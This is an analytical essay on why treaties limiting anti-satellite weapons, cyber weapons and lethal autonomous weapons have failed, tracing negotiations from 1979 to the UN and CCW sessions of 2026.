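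American and Soviet negotiators also had a dispute that inspections could not have settled. Both sides were willing to promise not to damage, destroy or change the trajectory of each other's satellites, but the Soviet side wanted an exception for satellites that committed "hostile acts". Buchheim (1979), who led the American delegation, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria* that he and his Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, argued about this in Vienna on 4 May. Khlestov said that a state might have only minutes or hours to stop a dangerous satellite, whereas withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months. Buchheim objected that the exception would legitimize violence in advance and let each side judge when it was justified. He offered consultations, amendments and a right to withdraw instead. He could not take seriously a threat that might suddenly "devour the whole city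 of Cleveland" because, he said, a state could not build such a thing in a day.

In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, from about March 1979, Vance explained that the Soviet Union worried about "illegal" satellites, such as those broadcasting directly to households, and about American satellites actually used by a third country such as China. He suggested protecting only satellites that one of the two parties had launched and still used, and referring in general terms to the right of self-defence.

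Vance thought an initial agreement, or at least an agreement in principle, was possible by the summit planned for June if the Soviet Union accepted a one-year suspension of tests. In mid-May he told the Soviet ambassador that the talks were making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. He named "hostile acts" as perhaps the hardest issue left. His private memorandum to Carter was also hopeful, so he was probably not just trying to encourage the Soviets.

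These documents complicate Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion that disagreements over how to tell peaceful spacecraft from weapons had stalled the talks well before relations collapsed. Verification was a serious problem for a ban on the weapons themselves. But by the spring of 1979 the delegations were negotiating a narrower agreement, a pause in testing and a promise not to attack satellites, and were still arguing about its exceptions.

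The United States and the Soviet Union had unequal anti-satellite programmes, which made even a pause in testing difficult. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a short moratorium would have stopped Soviet tests in space while American engineers continued their research on the ground. An indefinite moratorium might have left the United States permanently behind, with an untested weapon while the Soviet Union had a working one.

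### Did the end of détente stop an agreement?

The Vienna round of talks ended in June 1979 because both delegations needed to consult their governments. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States did not ratify the SALT II missile treaty, and the talks never resumed. Some scholars therefore blame their failure on renewed fears about the nuclear balance and the end of détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers in the 1970s.

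The timing only partly supports the view that the end of détente prevented a treaty. The two governments signed SALT II in the same month that the Vienna round ended, so relations were still good enough for a major arms agreement. Relations improved again in the late 1980s, when the superpowers accepted elaborate inspections of missiles, but they still did not agree on anti-satellite weapons. The end of détente is a good explanation for why nobody returned to the 1979 draft, but a poor one for why later attempts failed.

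The second attempt led to almost no negotiation. In August 1981, four months after the Shuttle *Columbia* first flew, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning all weapons in orbit. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) told the president's national security adviser that State Department analysts thought the Shuttle's performance had prompted the proposal, and that he agreed. The draft expressly covered reusable crewed spacecraft. It would have let both countries keep anti-satellite weapons launched from the ground or from aircraft, including the existing Soviet system.

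A second Soviet draft, in 1983, went much further. It required states to destroy their anti-satellite systems and stop testing, but it also prohibited any military use of crewed spacecraft. *ASAT Arms Control* judged that the United States was unlikely to accept this because it launched military satellites on the Shuttle. The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft.

In March 1984 the Reagan administration explained to Congress why it rejected a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. Congress had withheld $19.4 million for an American anti-satellite weapon until it received a report on space arms control. In the passages Vaynman and Volpe quote, the administration cited both the detection problem and the disclosure problem. It argued that some systems built for other missions were inherently able to attack satellites, which made it "impossible to verify compliance"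 with a comprehensive ban. It said inspections might help in principle, but the "disclosure of information" they involved could create "an unacceptable risk" to American military and civilian activities in space.

According to an administration statement on two House resolutions, kept in the CIA's online reading room, the United States and its allies relied on only a few satellites, so even small-scale cheating could do disproportionate harm. A few hidden interceptors might matter far more than a few hidden tanks. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat was large, and deterring it would have required a lot of monitoring.

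The administration also had reasons for refusing that were unrelated to inspections. In his letter accompanying the report (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan cited both the difficulties of verification and the threat from Soviet satellites used for reconnaissance and targeting. A government that wants to be able to shoot down such satellites has a reason to reject even a ban it could verify perfectly. The administration also used the report to press for an American weapon before Congress, which controlled the funding. The private warnings of 1977 are therefore better evidence that verification mattered, because they came from an administration that wanted a deal.

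The evidence on the third attempt, from 1987 to 1989, is thinner. Vaynman and Volpe write that American officials insisted on inspections but would not accept the security risks of being inspected themselves. But the memorandum they quote on the need for inspections dates from January 1985, two years before this round began. By then Reagan was also committed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, his 1983 plan for a missile shield that would have been partly in orbit, and the Soviet Union wanted to stop it. A broad ban on space weapons would have been hard to verify and would also have ended a programme Reagan refused to trade away, so we cannot tell from the failure of these talks which reason was decisive.

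### The Russian–Chinese draft

Russia and China presented a new draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2008 and revised it in June 2014. Its parties would promise not to place any weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against objects there. The United States rejected both versions. In analyses it submitted to the Conference, it objected mainly that the draft contained no means of verification and did not stop states from developing, testing and stockpiling ground-based anti-satellite weapons. Russia and China proposed to leave verification to a possible later protocol.

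China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with such a missile in January 2007, thirteen months before it presented the draft. The Space Review's *Space and nuclear deterrence* describes the large cloud of debris from the test and the concern it caused about deterring the use of space weapons. Under the draft, China could have kept that missile and tested it on another of its own satellites, while the United States would have had to give up any plan for interceptors in orbit.

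Both American objections to the text are accurate, but a better text would probably not have won over the US government of the time. The 2006 US national space policy, issued more than a year before the draft, opposed any new legal regime that would limit American access to or use of space. The 2010 policy was less absolute and allowed for arms control proposals that were equitable, effectively verifiable and in the national interest.

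Verification would have been harder in 2014 than in 1979. The revised draft defined a space weapon as an object produced or converted to do damage, and inspectors cannot see a satellite's purpose through a telescope on the ground. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a net for clearing debris, which closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites. Companies have also built constellations of thousands of satellites. Inspecting them all before launch would be a huge task and would expose the communications and imaging systems that armed forces depend on.

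### Why a limit on tests is easier

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, adding more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris to an orbit near that of the International Space Station. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. More than thirty countries made the same pledge, including Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and France. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do so. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. All three have destroyed satellites in tests, and none has made the pledge.

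The pledge avoids most of the difficulties that have prevented a ban on the weapons. A missile that hits a satellite leaves fragments that radars in several countries can track for years, so other states can detect a violation without inspecting factories or satellites. Tracking the fragments reveals very little about how the satellite works, which an inspection might expose. Civilian operators never need to smash a satellite at orbital speed, so the rule doesn't restrict them, and it protects their satellites from debris. A state that conducts such a test also endangers its own satellites. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is a closed deal, with near-certain detection and no inspections to exploit.

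Stopping tests can also weaken the capability being tested. As American officials prepared for the talks with the Soviet Union, Brzezinski reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had advised that for a reliable interceptor "we must test against targets in space". Officials drew up a framework on similar lines. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* lists tests in space, which officials could observe, among the things to prohibit, and research and tests that stop short of space among the things to permit.

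The 2022 pledge still allows a state to own anti-satellite missiles and to fire one at an empty point in space. It also does not cover lasers, jamming or satellites that attack other satellites. A state that has already proved its weapon gives up less under the pledge than one that has not. The same inequality made a test ban awkward for the United States in 1979. By 2022 the United States could renounce further tests without giving up much, because in 2008 it had shot down one of its own failing satellites with a ship-launched missile defence interceptor.

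Limiting a ban to observable acts is not enough to secure agreement. In 1979 the two sides discussed a promise not to attack satellites, which also concerned acts, but they could not agree on when a state might attack one in self-defence. A test ban avoids that question because no state needs to conduct a test in self-defence.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Even the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is now disputed. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite to attack other satellites, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes Russia as reportedly experimenting with one. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to call on states not to develop such weapons. The call not to develop them would have gone further than the Outer Space Treaty,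 which forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one on the ground for that purpose. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution.

Russia argued that the Council should oppose weapons of every kind in space. It offered its own resolution in May, which received seven votes, two fewer than it needed. The United States and its allies saw the Russian text as a distraction from the nuclear satellite. Russia accused them of singling out one kind of weapon to avoid limits on the others. The UN's working groups have had the same disagreement, with Western governments preferring rules on responsible behaviour and Russia and China preferring a treaty against weapons in orbit.

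The General Assembly set up two groups to pursue these approaches, then replaced both with a single group for 2025 to 2028. Its mandate, reproduced in nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026), is to submit recommendations on preventing an arms race in space. It meets in Geneva for two five-day sessions a year. By early December 2026 the group had completed its second year and made very little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, said the opposing sides seemed to be living in two different worlds.

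Russia's 2021 test appears to be the latest in which a missile destroyed a satellite. Other weapons work has continued, and Newsroom America mentions reports of a possible new Chinese space weapon.

The United States is trying to build Golden Dome, a national missile defence system of the kind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once prohibited. President Donald Trump announced it in May 2025. Its most disputed part is a fleet of satellites designed to ram missiles while their engines are still burning, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains. Because these interceptors would destroy their targets by collision, the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid them. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) reports that companies are competing to build the constellation, which does not exist yet. According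 to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*, the programme's first phase has the more limited aim of deterring an attack meant to kill American leaders or a small attack by a "rogue" state.

By August 2026 the Golden Dome programme had obligated 90 per cent of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). In November its deputy director told DefenseScoop that work was going ahead (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). A treaty against weapons in orbit would now require the United States to cancel the programme, however compliance was verified.

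Golden Dome may not last, according to Waterman (2026) in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, because of its expected cost of $1 trillion, partisan disputes and its close association with Trump. Perkovich suggests that the United States could test China's willingness to negotiate by offering to trade limits on interceptors for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. He also thinks that compromising with a rival now does American politicians so much political damage at home that few would support any agreement Russia or China could accept.

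## Why is there no treaty on cyber weapons?

Russia has been the main advocate of a treaty on cyber weapons and the United States its main opponent, as with weapons in orbit. In 1998 Russia introduced a resolution on information technology and international security, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. The resolution invited governments to submit their views on threats, definitions and possible international principles, but imposed no limits.

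Western governments distrusted the idea from the beginning, partly because of what Russian officials meant by "information security". The term covers what people read and watch as well as the computers they use. Russia's 2011 draft convention defined "information war" to include mass psychological campaigns to destabilise another country, so hostile news coverage might have qualified as an attack. A code of conduct that Russia, China and two Central Asian states sent to the UN the same year would have committed governments to curbing information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. American and European officials feared that such rules would give censorship international approval.

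They also doubted that anyone could check compliance, since a team of hackers needs little more than an office and an internet connection. The United States was also cautious because it was ahead in cyber weapons and stood to lose more from a limit on them. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

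### The expert groups and the eleven norms

The General Assembly gave the subject to a series of small groups of government experts, and later to bodies open to every UN member. All of them worked by consensus.

| Period | UN body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | First expert group, 15 states | No agreed report |
| 2009–2010 | Second expert group, 15 states | Short report recommending more dialogue |
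| 2012–2013 | Third expert group, 15 states | Agreement that the UN Charter applies |
| 2014–2015 | Fourth expert group, 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | Fifth expert group, 25 states | No agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | Sixth expert group, 25 states, and a working group open to all | Agreed reports from both |
| 2021–2025 | Second working group open to all | Agreement to set up a permanent body |
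| From 2026 | Global Mechanism, open to all | First substantive session in July 2026 |

The first group, which began work in 2004, failed because its members disagreed about whether harmful content was a matter of international security and whether military uses of computer networks needed new law. Both questions are still disputed.

The 2015 group got further by writing voluntary norms. Under them, states should:

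- cooperate to make information technology more secure;
- consider all the relevant information before assigning blame for an incident;
- not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations;
- exchange information and help to prosecute criminals and terrorists;
- respect human rights online, including privacy;
- not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law;
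- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond when a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help;
- keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly;
- not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams, or use their own to attack others.

Most of these norms concern cooperation and self-protection, and none stops a state from building cyber weapons or spying with them. The most important restraint is the norm on critical infrastructure. *Back to Square One?*, a paper from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes it as a peacetime rule against targeting such systems. But the norm covers only activity that is "contrary to" a state's existing obligations, so a government that considers its operation lawful can claim to be respecting it.

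The 2015 experts also used careful wording to avoid the hardest legal questions. They listed the principles of "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction" without naming their source, the law of armed conflict. They said the UN Charter applies "in its entirety", which implied the right of self-defence in Article 51 without mentioning it.

### The collapse of 2017

The next group had to explain how international law applied, which made such wording harder to keep. Its talks collapsed on 23 June 2017. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed additions to the 2015 text: self-defence, the law of armed conflict, and the right to respond to another state's unlawful acts. The last was a veiled reference to countermeasures, otherwise unlawful steps a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The standard example is hacking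 back into the network behind an unlawful intrusion.

Cuba was the only objecting state to publish its reasons. Its representative said the draft equated malicious uses of computers with armed attacks, and applying the law of armed conflict would "legitimize a scenario of war". Cuba also opposed unilateral responses and wanted states to settle such incidents through multilateral procedures.

These legal arguments are weak. Very few cyber operations do enough harm to count as an armed attack, and the law of armed conflict restrains both sides in a war without approving of the war. Cuba's position makes more sense politically. Just Security points out that a country without the technical means to trace an attack gains little from a right to retaliate. It might also be accused on the basis of intelligence it cannot examine. The American negotiator concluded, more harshly, that the objectors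 believed they were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints".

*The Year in Review* (Grigsby, 2017) describes two competing accounts of the failure. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the report, but Cuba refused a deal at the last moment. In the other, failure was inevitable because China, Russia and the United States had irreconcilable views of conflict in cyberspace.

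Later events give some support to both. The 2021 expert group included Russia and China but not Cuba, and its report named the law of armed conflict, adding that this in no way legitimised conflict. So Cuba may well have been the decisive obstacle on that point. But the 2021 report returned to the vague 2015 language on a state's right to respond and did not mention countermeasures. CCDCOE also reports that Russia and China voiced opposition in 2017, so Cuba was not alone in objecting, even if it was the last to refuse. Andrei Krutskikh, Russia's chief cyber diplomat, argued that states needed reliable ways to identify an attacker before they adopted permissive rules on self-defence and countermeasures.

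### Why the weapons themselves are so hard to limit

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote one called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows file sharing to give an intruder control of other people's computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. On 27 June, four days after the UN talks collapsed, attackers used it again in NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

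If a treaty had required the NSA to declare and destroy EternalBlue, deleting the file in front of inspectors would not have proved that the weapon was gone, since a copy fits on a memory stick and the programmers would still know how it worked. Showing inspectors the code would also have deprived the United States of the weapon, because a rival could have used what it learned to protect its own computers or build its own version. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, which made EternalBlue useless against any computer that installed it. Inspection can therefore destroy the value of weapons a state is allowed to keep, which is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security.

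A ban on possessing the code would also have applied to the people who defend networks. Researchers soon added a version of EternalBlue to Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into their clients' systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. The tester and the criminal can run the same code on the same kind of machine, and the only difference is that the tester has permission.

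*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives general reasons to doubt that a treaty could control cyber weapons. States cannot compare arsenals by counting, because programs can be regenerated endlessly and many work only against one particular target. Malicious software can be written almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks and would learn about their vulnerabilities. States could instead monitor rivals by spying on their networks. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos without touching them, but a spy who breaks into a network to check compliance looks the same as one preparing an attack, so monitoring could set off the crisis the treaty was meant to prevent.

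In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms agreement can survive some undetected cheating, but much less when a state can arm quickly. A skilled team that already knows of a flaw may need only days or weeks to write an exploit, so the sceptics' conclusion holds for a ban on the tools.

Governments have not agreed on what a cyber weapon is. A definition based on what a program can do would also cover the tools security testers use, while one based on its purpose would require knowing what the owner intends. Russia's 2011 draft defined an information weapon by its intended use in information war, which revived the dispute over content. In July 2026, Cuba was still asking the UN for common definitions of basic terms such as "cyber incident".

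Export controls show that a workable definition has to be much narrower. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined "intrusion software" as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections in order to take or change data or make the machine run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver and command this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In response to security companies' objections, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017. The controls do not limit what a government may build for its own use, and some of the states with the most active hackers, including China, Iran and North Korea, are not members.

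### Could states ban acts or targets instead?

Some governments would rather prohibit certain uses of cyber weapons than the weapons themselves. According to Grigsby, Brazil suggested a legal framework in October 2017 that would prohibit states from deliberately inserting vulnerabilities into supply chains, compromising other states' "information security", or being the first to use offensive cyber operations. A narrower option would be to make the 2015 norms on power grids, hospitals and emergency response teams binding.

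Rules of this kind avoid the problem of counting and inspecting code, because a power cut is visible without access to anyone's network. They resemble the pledge not to destroy satellites in tests, but breaches are harder to trace. Radar and satellites can usually show which country launched a missile, whereas the victims of a cyber attack may not know who caused the damage.

Switzerland told the UN in July 2026 that attackers commonly route their operations through rented servers and hacked consumer devices in third countries. The European Union complained that states were using criminals and private companies as deniable proxies. Governments have nevertheless become better at tracing operations to those responsible. Britain said at the same meeting that it had supported attributing to Russian intelligence a failed attack on Poland's energy system, which could have left up to 500,000 people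 without electricity in winter.

Convincing other states that a violation occurred is harder than detecting it. Borghard and Lonergan note that not all parties to a treaty could investigate for themselves. The best evidence may come from inside the attacker's networks, and publishing it would reveal how the accuser gained access. Russia wants states to be obliged to provide evidence when they accuse others, and Cuba complains that no impartial body exists to determine where an attack came from. Both positions sound reasonable, but acting on either could also help a guilty state, since its accusers would have to choose between exposing their sources and dropping the charge.

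Espionage makes it difficult to decide which acts to ban. To shut down a power grid, an attacker usually has to break in first and stay hidden, sometimes for months, as a spy does. A treaty that banned only causing damage would let states prepare attacks on one another's grids in peacetime, but one that also banned breaking in would outlaw spying, which no major power is likely to give up.

The most relevant test so far is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. It did not cover other espionage. American security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun the year before, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A limit on acts may restrain a state for a time, but the evidence is too mixed to show that this promise did.

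### A permanent forum without a treaty

After the talks collapsed in 2017, India and Switzerland suggested a standing UN committee on cyberspace, modelled on the one for outer space. Grigsby thought the United States would resist, because the space committee had produced at least four treaties. The same fear of new treaties shaped the talks that did create a permanent body.

Those talks took place in the working group of 2021 to 2025, which held eleven substantive sessions under Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The report established what Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls the UN's first "permanent mechanism" for the subject.

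An earlier draft had included a dedicated group on international law, which a number of African states wanted. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that some European states and the United States worried the group would become a place to propose a binding treaty, and the negotiators dropped it. Supporters of existing law also lost references to the law of armed conflict, which disappeared during the final week, while a minority's proposals for new conventions stayed in the draft, according to Digital Watch. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts it as a success that the outcome avoided treaty negotiations despite pressure from a small coalition led by Russia.

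The new body, the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles that each end with a review conference. It has no end date, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) argues that this removes the deadlines that used to push states to agree. Like its predecessors, it decides by consensus. A single state can also exclude an outside organisation without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants this way, including companies and researchers with technical knowledge that governments lack.

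Its first substantive session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate on a treaty:

- Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela supported new binding rules. China called Russia's proposed convention "a very good basis for discussion".
- South Korea, Israel and Ukraine opposed a new treaty, and Ireland called the idea premature. France said that the treaty's keenest defenders were trampling on the law that already existed.
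- Kiribati, New Zealand and other Pacific states wanted help in understanding existing law before anyone negotiated more of it. Kiribati, which had sent three people, described its position as one of "sequence" and not opposition.
- Brazil saw no contradiction between existing law and possible new obligations, and Cameroon and Malawi were open to a treaty if states first found real gaps.

Russia argued that voluntary rules were not enough and that only a treaty could guarantee compliance. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in the preparatory talks, adds that binding obligations could help stop malicious software from spreading. But Russia also refused to let states report to one another through a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms. It said that states could implement only treaty obligations, so it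 might accept reporting under a treaty. Still, its objection gives other governments little reason to expect it to welcome outside checks.

### What states said about AI

Delegations raised AI throughout the debate on threats, describing it as a way to find vulnerabilities automatically, speed up attacks and help less skilled attackers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). The EU said that attackers were using new models to exploit previously unknown flaws almost as soon as they were discovered. Algeria worried that a few actors would control the most advanced capabilities while many countries could not defend themselves.

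Governments disagreed about how the Global Mechanism should address AI. In the United Nations transcript for 20 July, Türkiye proposed voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and deploying highly capable models, with "responsible access" to their most sensitive capabilities. It also wanted states to share risk assessments and information about incidents. Switzerland saw no need for new norms, because the existing ones apply to any technology. Estonia said the forum should study how AI changes cyber threats, but was not meant for negotiating rules on AI governance, which other UN talks were handling.

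The 2015 norms apply to how states behave, whatever tools they use, so they already cover a government that attacks a hospital with the help of AI. They were not written for a company deciding whether to release a model that can find and exploit flaws, a decision Türkiye's proposal would address. The Mechanism's two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states build their defences, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

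### The treaty that states did agree on

Russia has had more success in getting a treaty on cybercrime. It never signed the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which 82 countries have joined, and proposed a global replacement. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in October 2025. Russia told the Global Mechanism that 78 countries had signed it. The UN convention takes effect after 40 ratifications.

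The convention requires its parties to criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud, and to help one another investigate. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) explains that governments must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time and preserve electronic evidence, although they need not store everyone's communications. Russia had also asked for offences such as extremism and subversion, but the final text left them out. Western governments therefore had good reason to suspect that Russia wanted to regulate content, but the negotiations show that they could keep most of that regulation out of a treaty.

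The convention does not support the conclusion Iran drew from it in July 2026, that existing law is inadequate and states should now negotiate binding rules on their own conduct. It commits governments to pursue criminals, which most want to do anyway, and does not require them to give up any military or intelligence operations. Compliance is also easier to judge than it would be under rules on state conduct, because a state's criminal laws are public and other governments know whether it answers their requests for evidence.

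The procedure also differed, because the committee that drafted the convention could have adopted a text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single state could block it. The same committee is due to begin talks in January 2027 on an additional protocol, which could add more crimes. Russia can then seek again the offences it wanted that were left out of the convention. Its parliament is expected to consider ratifying the convention with reservations.

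## Why did thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons produce no treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 in the CCW, which decides by consensus. The committee that drafted the cybercrime convention could vote if consensus failed, but the CCW cannot, and a few governments have used this rule to block a large majority. The rule let them refuse a treaty, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. Inspections, a major issue in the disputes over space weapons, hardly came up.

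### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Israel's Harpy is a small drone with a warhead that has been in service since the 1990s. It circles over an area and searches for radar signals. When it detects one that matches a type stored in its memory, it dives onto the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target but not the particular radar, and may not know whether there is one.

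The Harpy fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. In a 2022 working paper, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal systems that no human can control or stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn to do more than their makers expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so governments would give up little by banning it, and the ban would not affect the Harpy.

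The CCW's expert group did not agree on a description of autonomous weapons until September 2026. Shortly before it did, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read the text in a session that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September. He said the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its designers built it for. A weapon fits the description if the people planning an attack give it only a category of target and leave it to select which objects to attack, but not if they have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. On that reading, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, while a drone that loses its radio link to jamming but keeps chasing the one tank its pilot selected probably is not.

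A test based on capability avoids the guesswork about an owner's intentions that makes biological research and cyber weapons so hard to regulate, but it also covers a lot of existing equipment. Many warships, for example, carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, although crews usually supervise them.

Most supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, but they mean different things by it. For the Harpy, it could mean that someone must approve each strike, which would defeat the weapon's purpose. It could also mean only that the crew must limit the area, flying time and type of target, which a careful crew would do anyway. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "control".

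In 2025 the group's draft combined judgment and control in one phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegations argued over what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) named the definition of these weapons and human control as key disagreements, and thought treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

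### From the first meeting to a draft text

CCW members decided in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons, which took place in May 2014. The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots* reported at the time that only Cuba, Pakistan, Egypt, Ecuador and the Vatican backed a ban. The members set up a formal expert group in 2016.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality and assess their risks. They also state that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not binding and do not identify any weapon that a state should give up. At the end of 2021 the previous review conference failed to agree to open negotiations.

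The group got a more specific mandate in 2023, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording let states draft possible rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. In den Bosch put forward a "rolling text" at the group's second session of 2024 and kept revising it until September 2026. Progress was slow, and after the August 2024 session Varella complained in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024) that the group could hardly be further from a meaningful outcome.

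The rolling text had two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully, for example because their users could not anticipate or limit the effects. The second would allow the rest under conditions, such as limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states were still debating which weapons belonged in which tier.

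The ICRC wants the first tier to include all systems that are unpredictable or that target people. Under its proposal, an army could use a Harpy over a battlefield with restrictions, but not a drone that picks out individual soldiers by their appearance. The 2025 draft contained no ban on anti-personnel systems, and Article 36 thought this was unlikely to change soon (*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*).

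Outside the CCW, the General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. The next resolution won 156 votes in committee in November 2025. It called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The United States supported the first two resolutions but joined Russia in voting against this one.

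### The last week of drafting

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Delegations gave their opinions of it the following week, at a meeting to prepare the review conference, and an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what they said. Even governments that welcomed the report listed things that had been in earlier drafts and were now missing:

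- the requirement that weapons be reliable and predictable, and that people be able to trace how they reached a result;
- a new legal review after someone modifies a weapon;
- human authorisation for significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets;
- the prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit;
- any reference to ethical considerations.

American and Russian diplomats made the cuts over about fifteen hours behind closed doors, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The United States and Russia also reportedly removed a requirement that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria, which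 was in the room, said only that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The United States described the same week differently. It said the group had run out of time to agree on how existing law applies and when to review modified weapons, and it wanted more work on both. This is hard to reconcile with the Post's account, which rests on three sources and documents the newspaper had seen.

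The report kept the description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, a list of measures to reduce risk, and the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Governments disagreed on whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said they had. Cuba said the final text no longer reflected them, and Brazil said the text had diluted the prohibitions.

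### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that the law of armed conflict applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that humans should control such weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm to civilians.

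The United States favours voluntary norms, according to Jurist, and largely wants to leave controls to individual states. At the September meeting, its delegation proposed several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their existing obligations.

India warned against rules that would impede legitimate research and against the "stigmatization" of new technologies. It said states "inhabit different security realities" and asked for enough time to keep deliberating. Israel stressed that the agreed elements did not determine what kind of document might follow, and said it was ready to keep talking.

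China's position is more ambiguous. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted members to agree on the next mandate by consensus. This does not commit China to supporting or opposing a treaty, and it has no need to choose while other countries refuse one.

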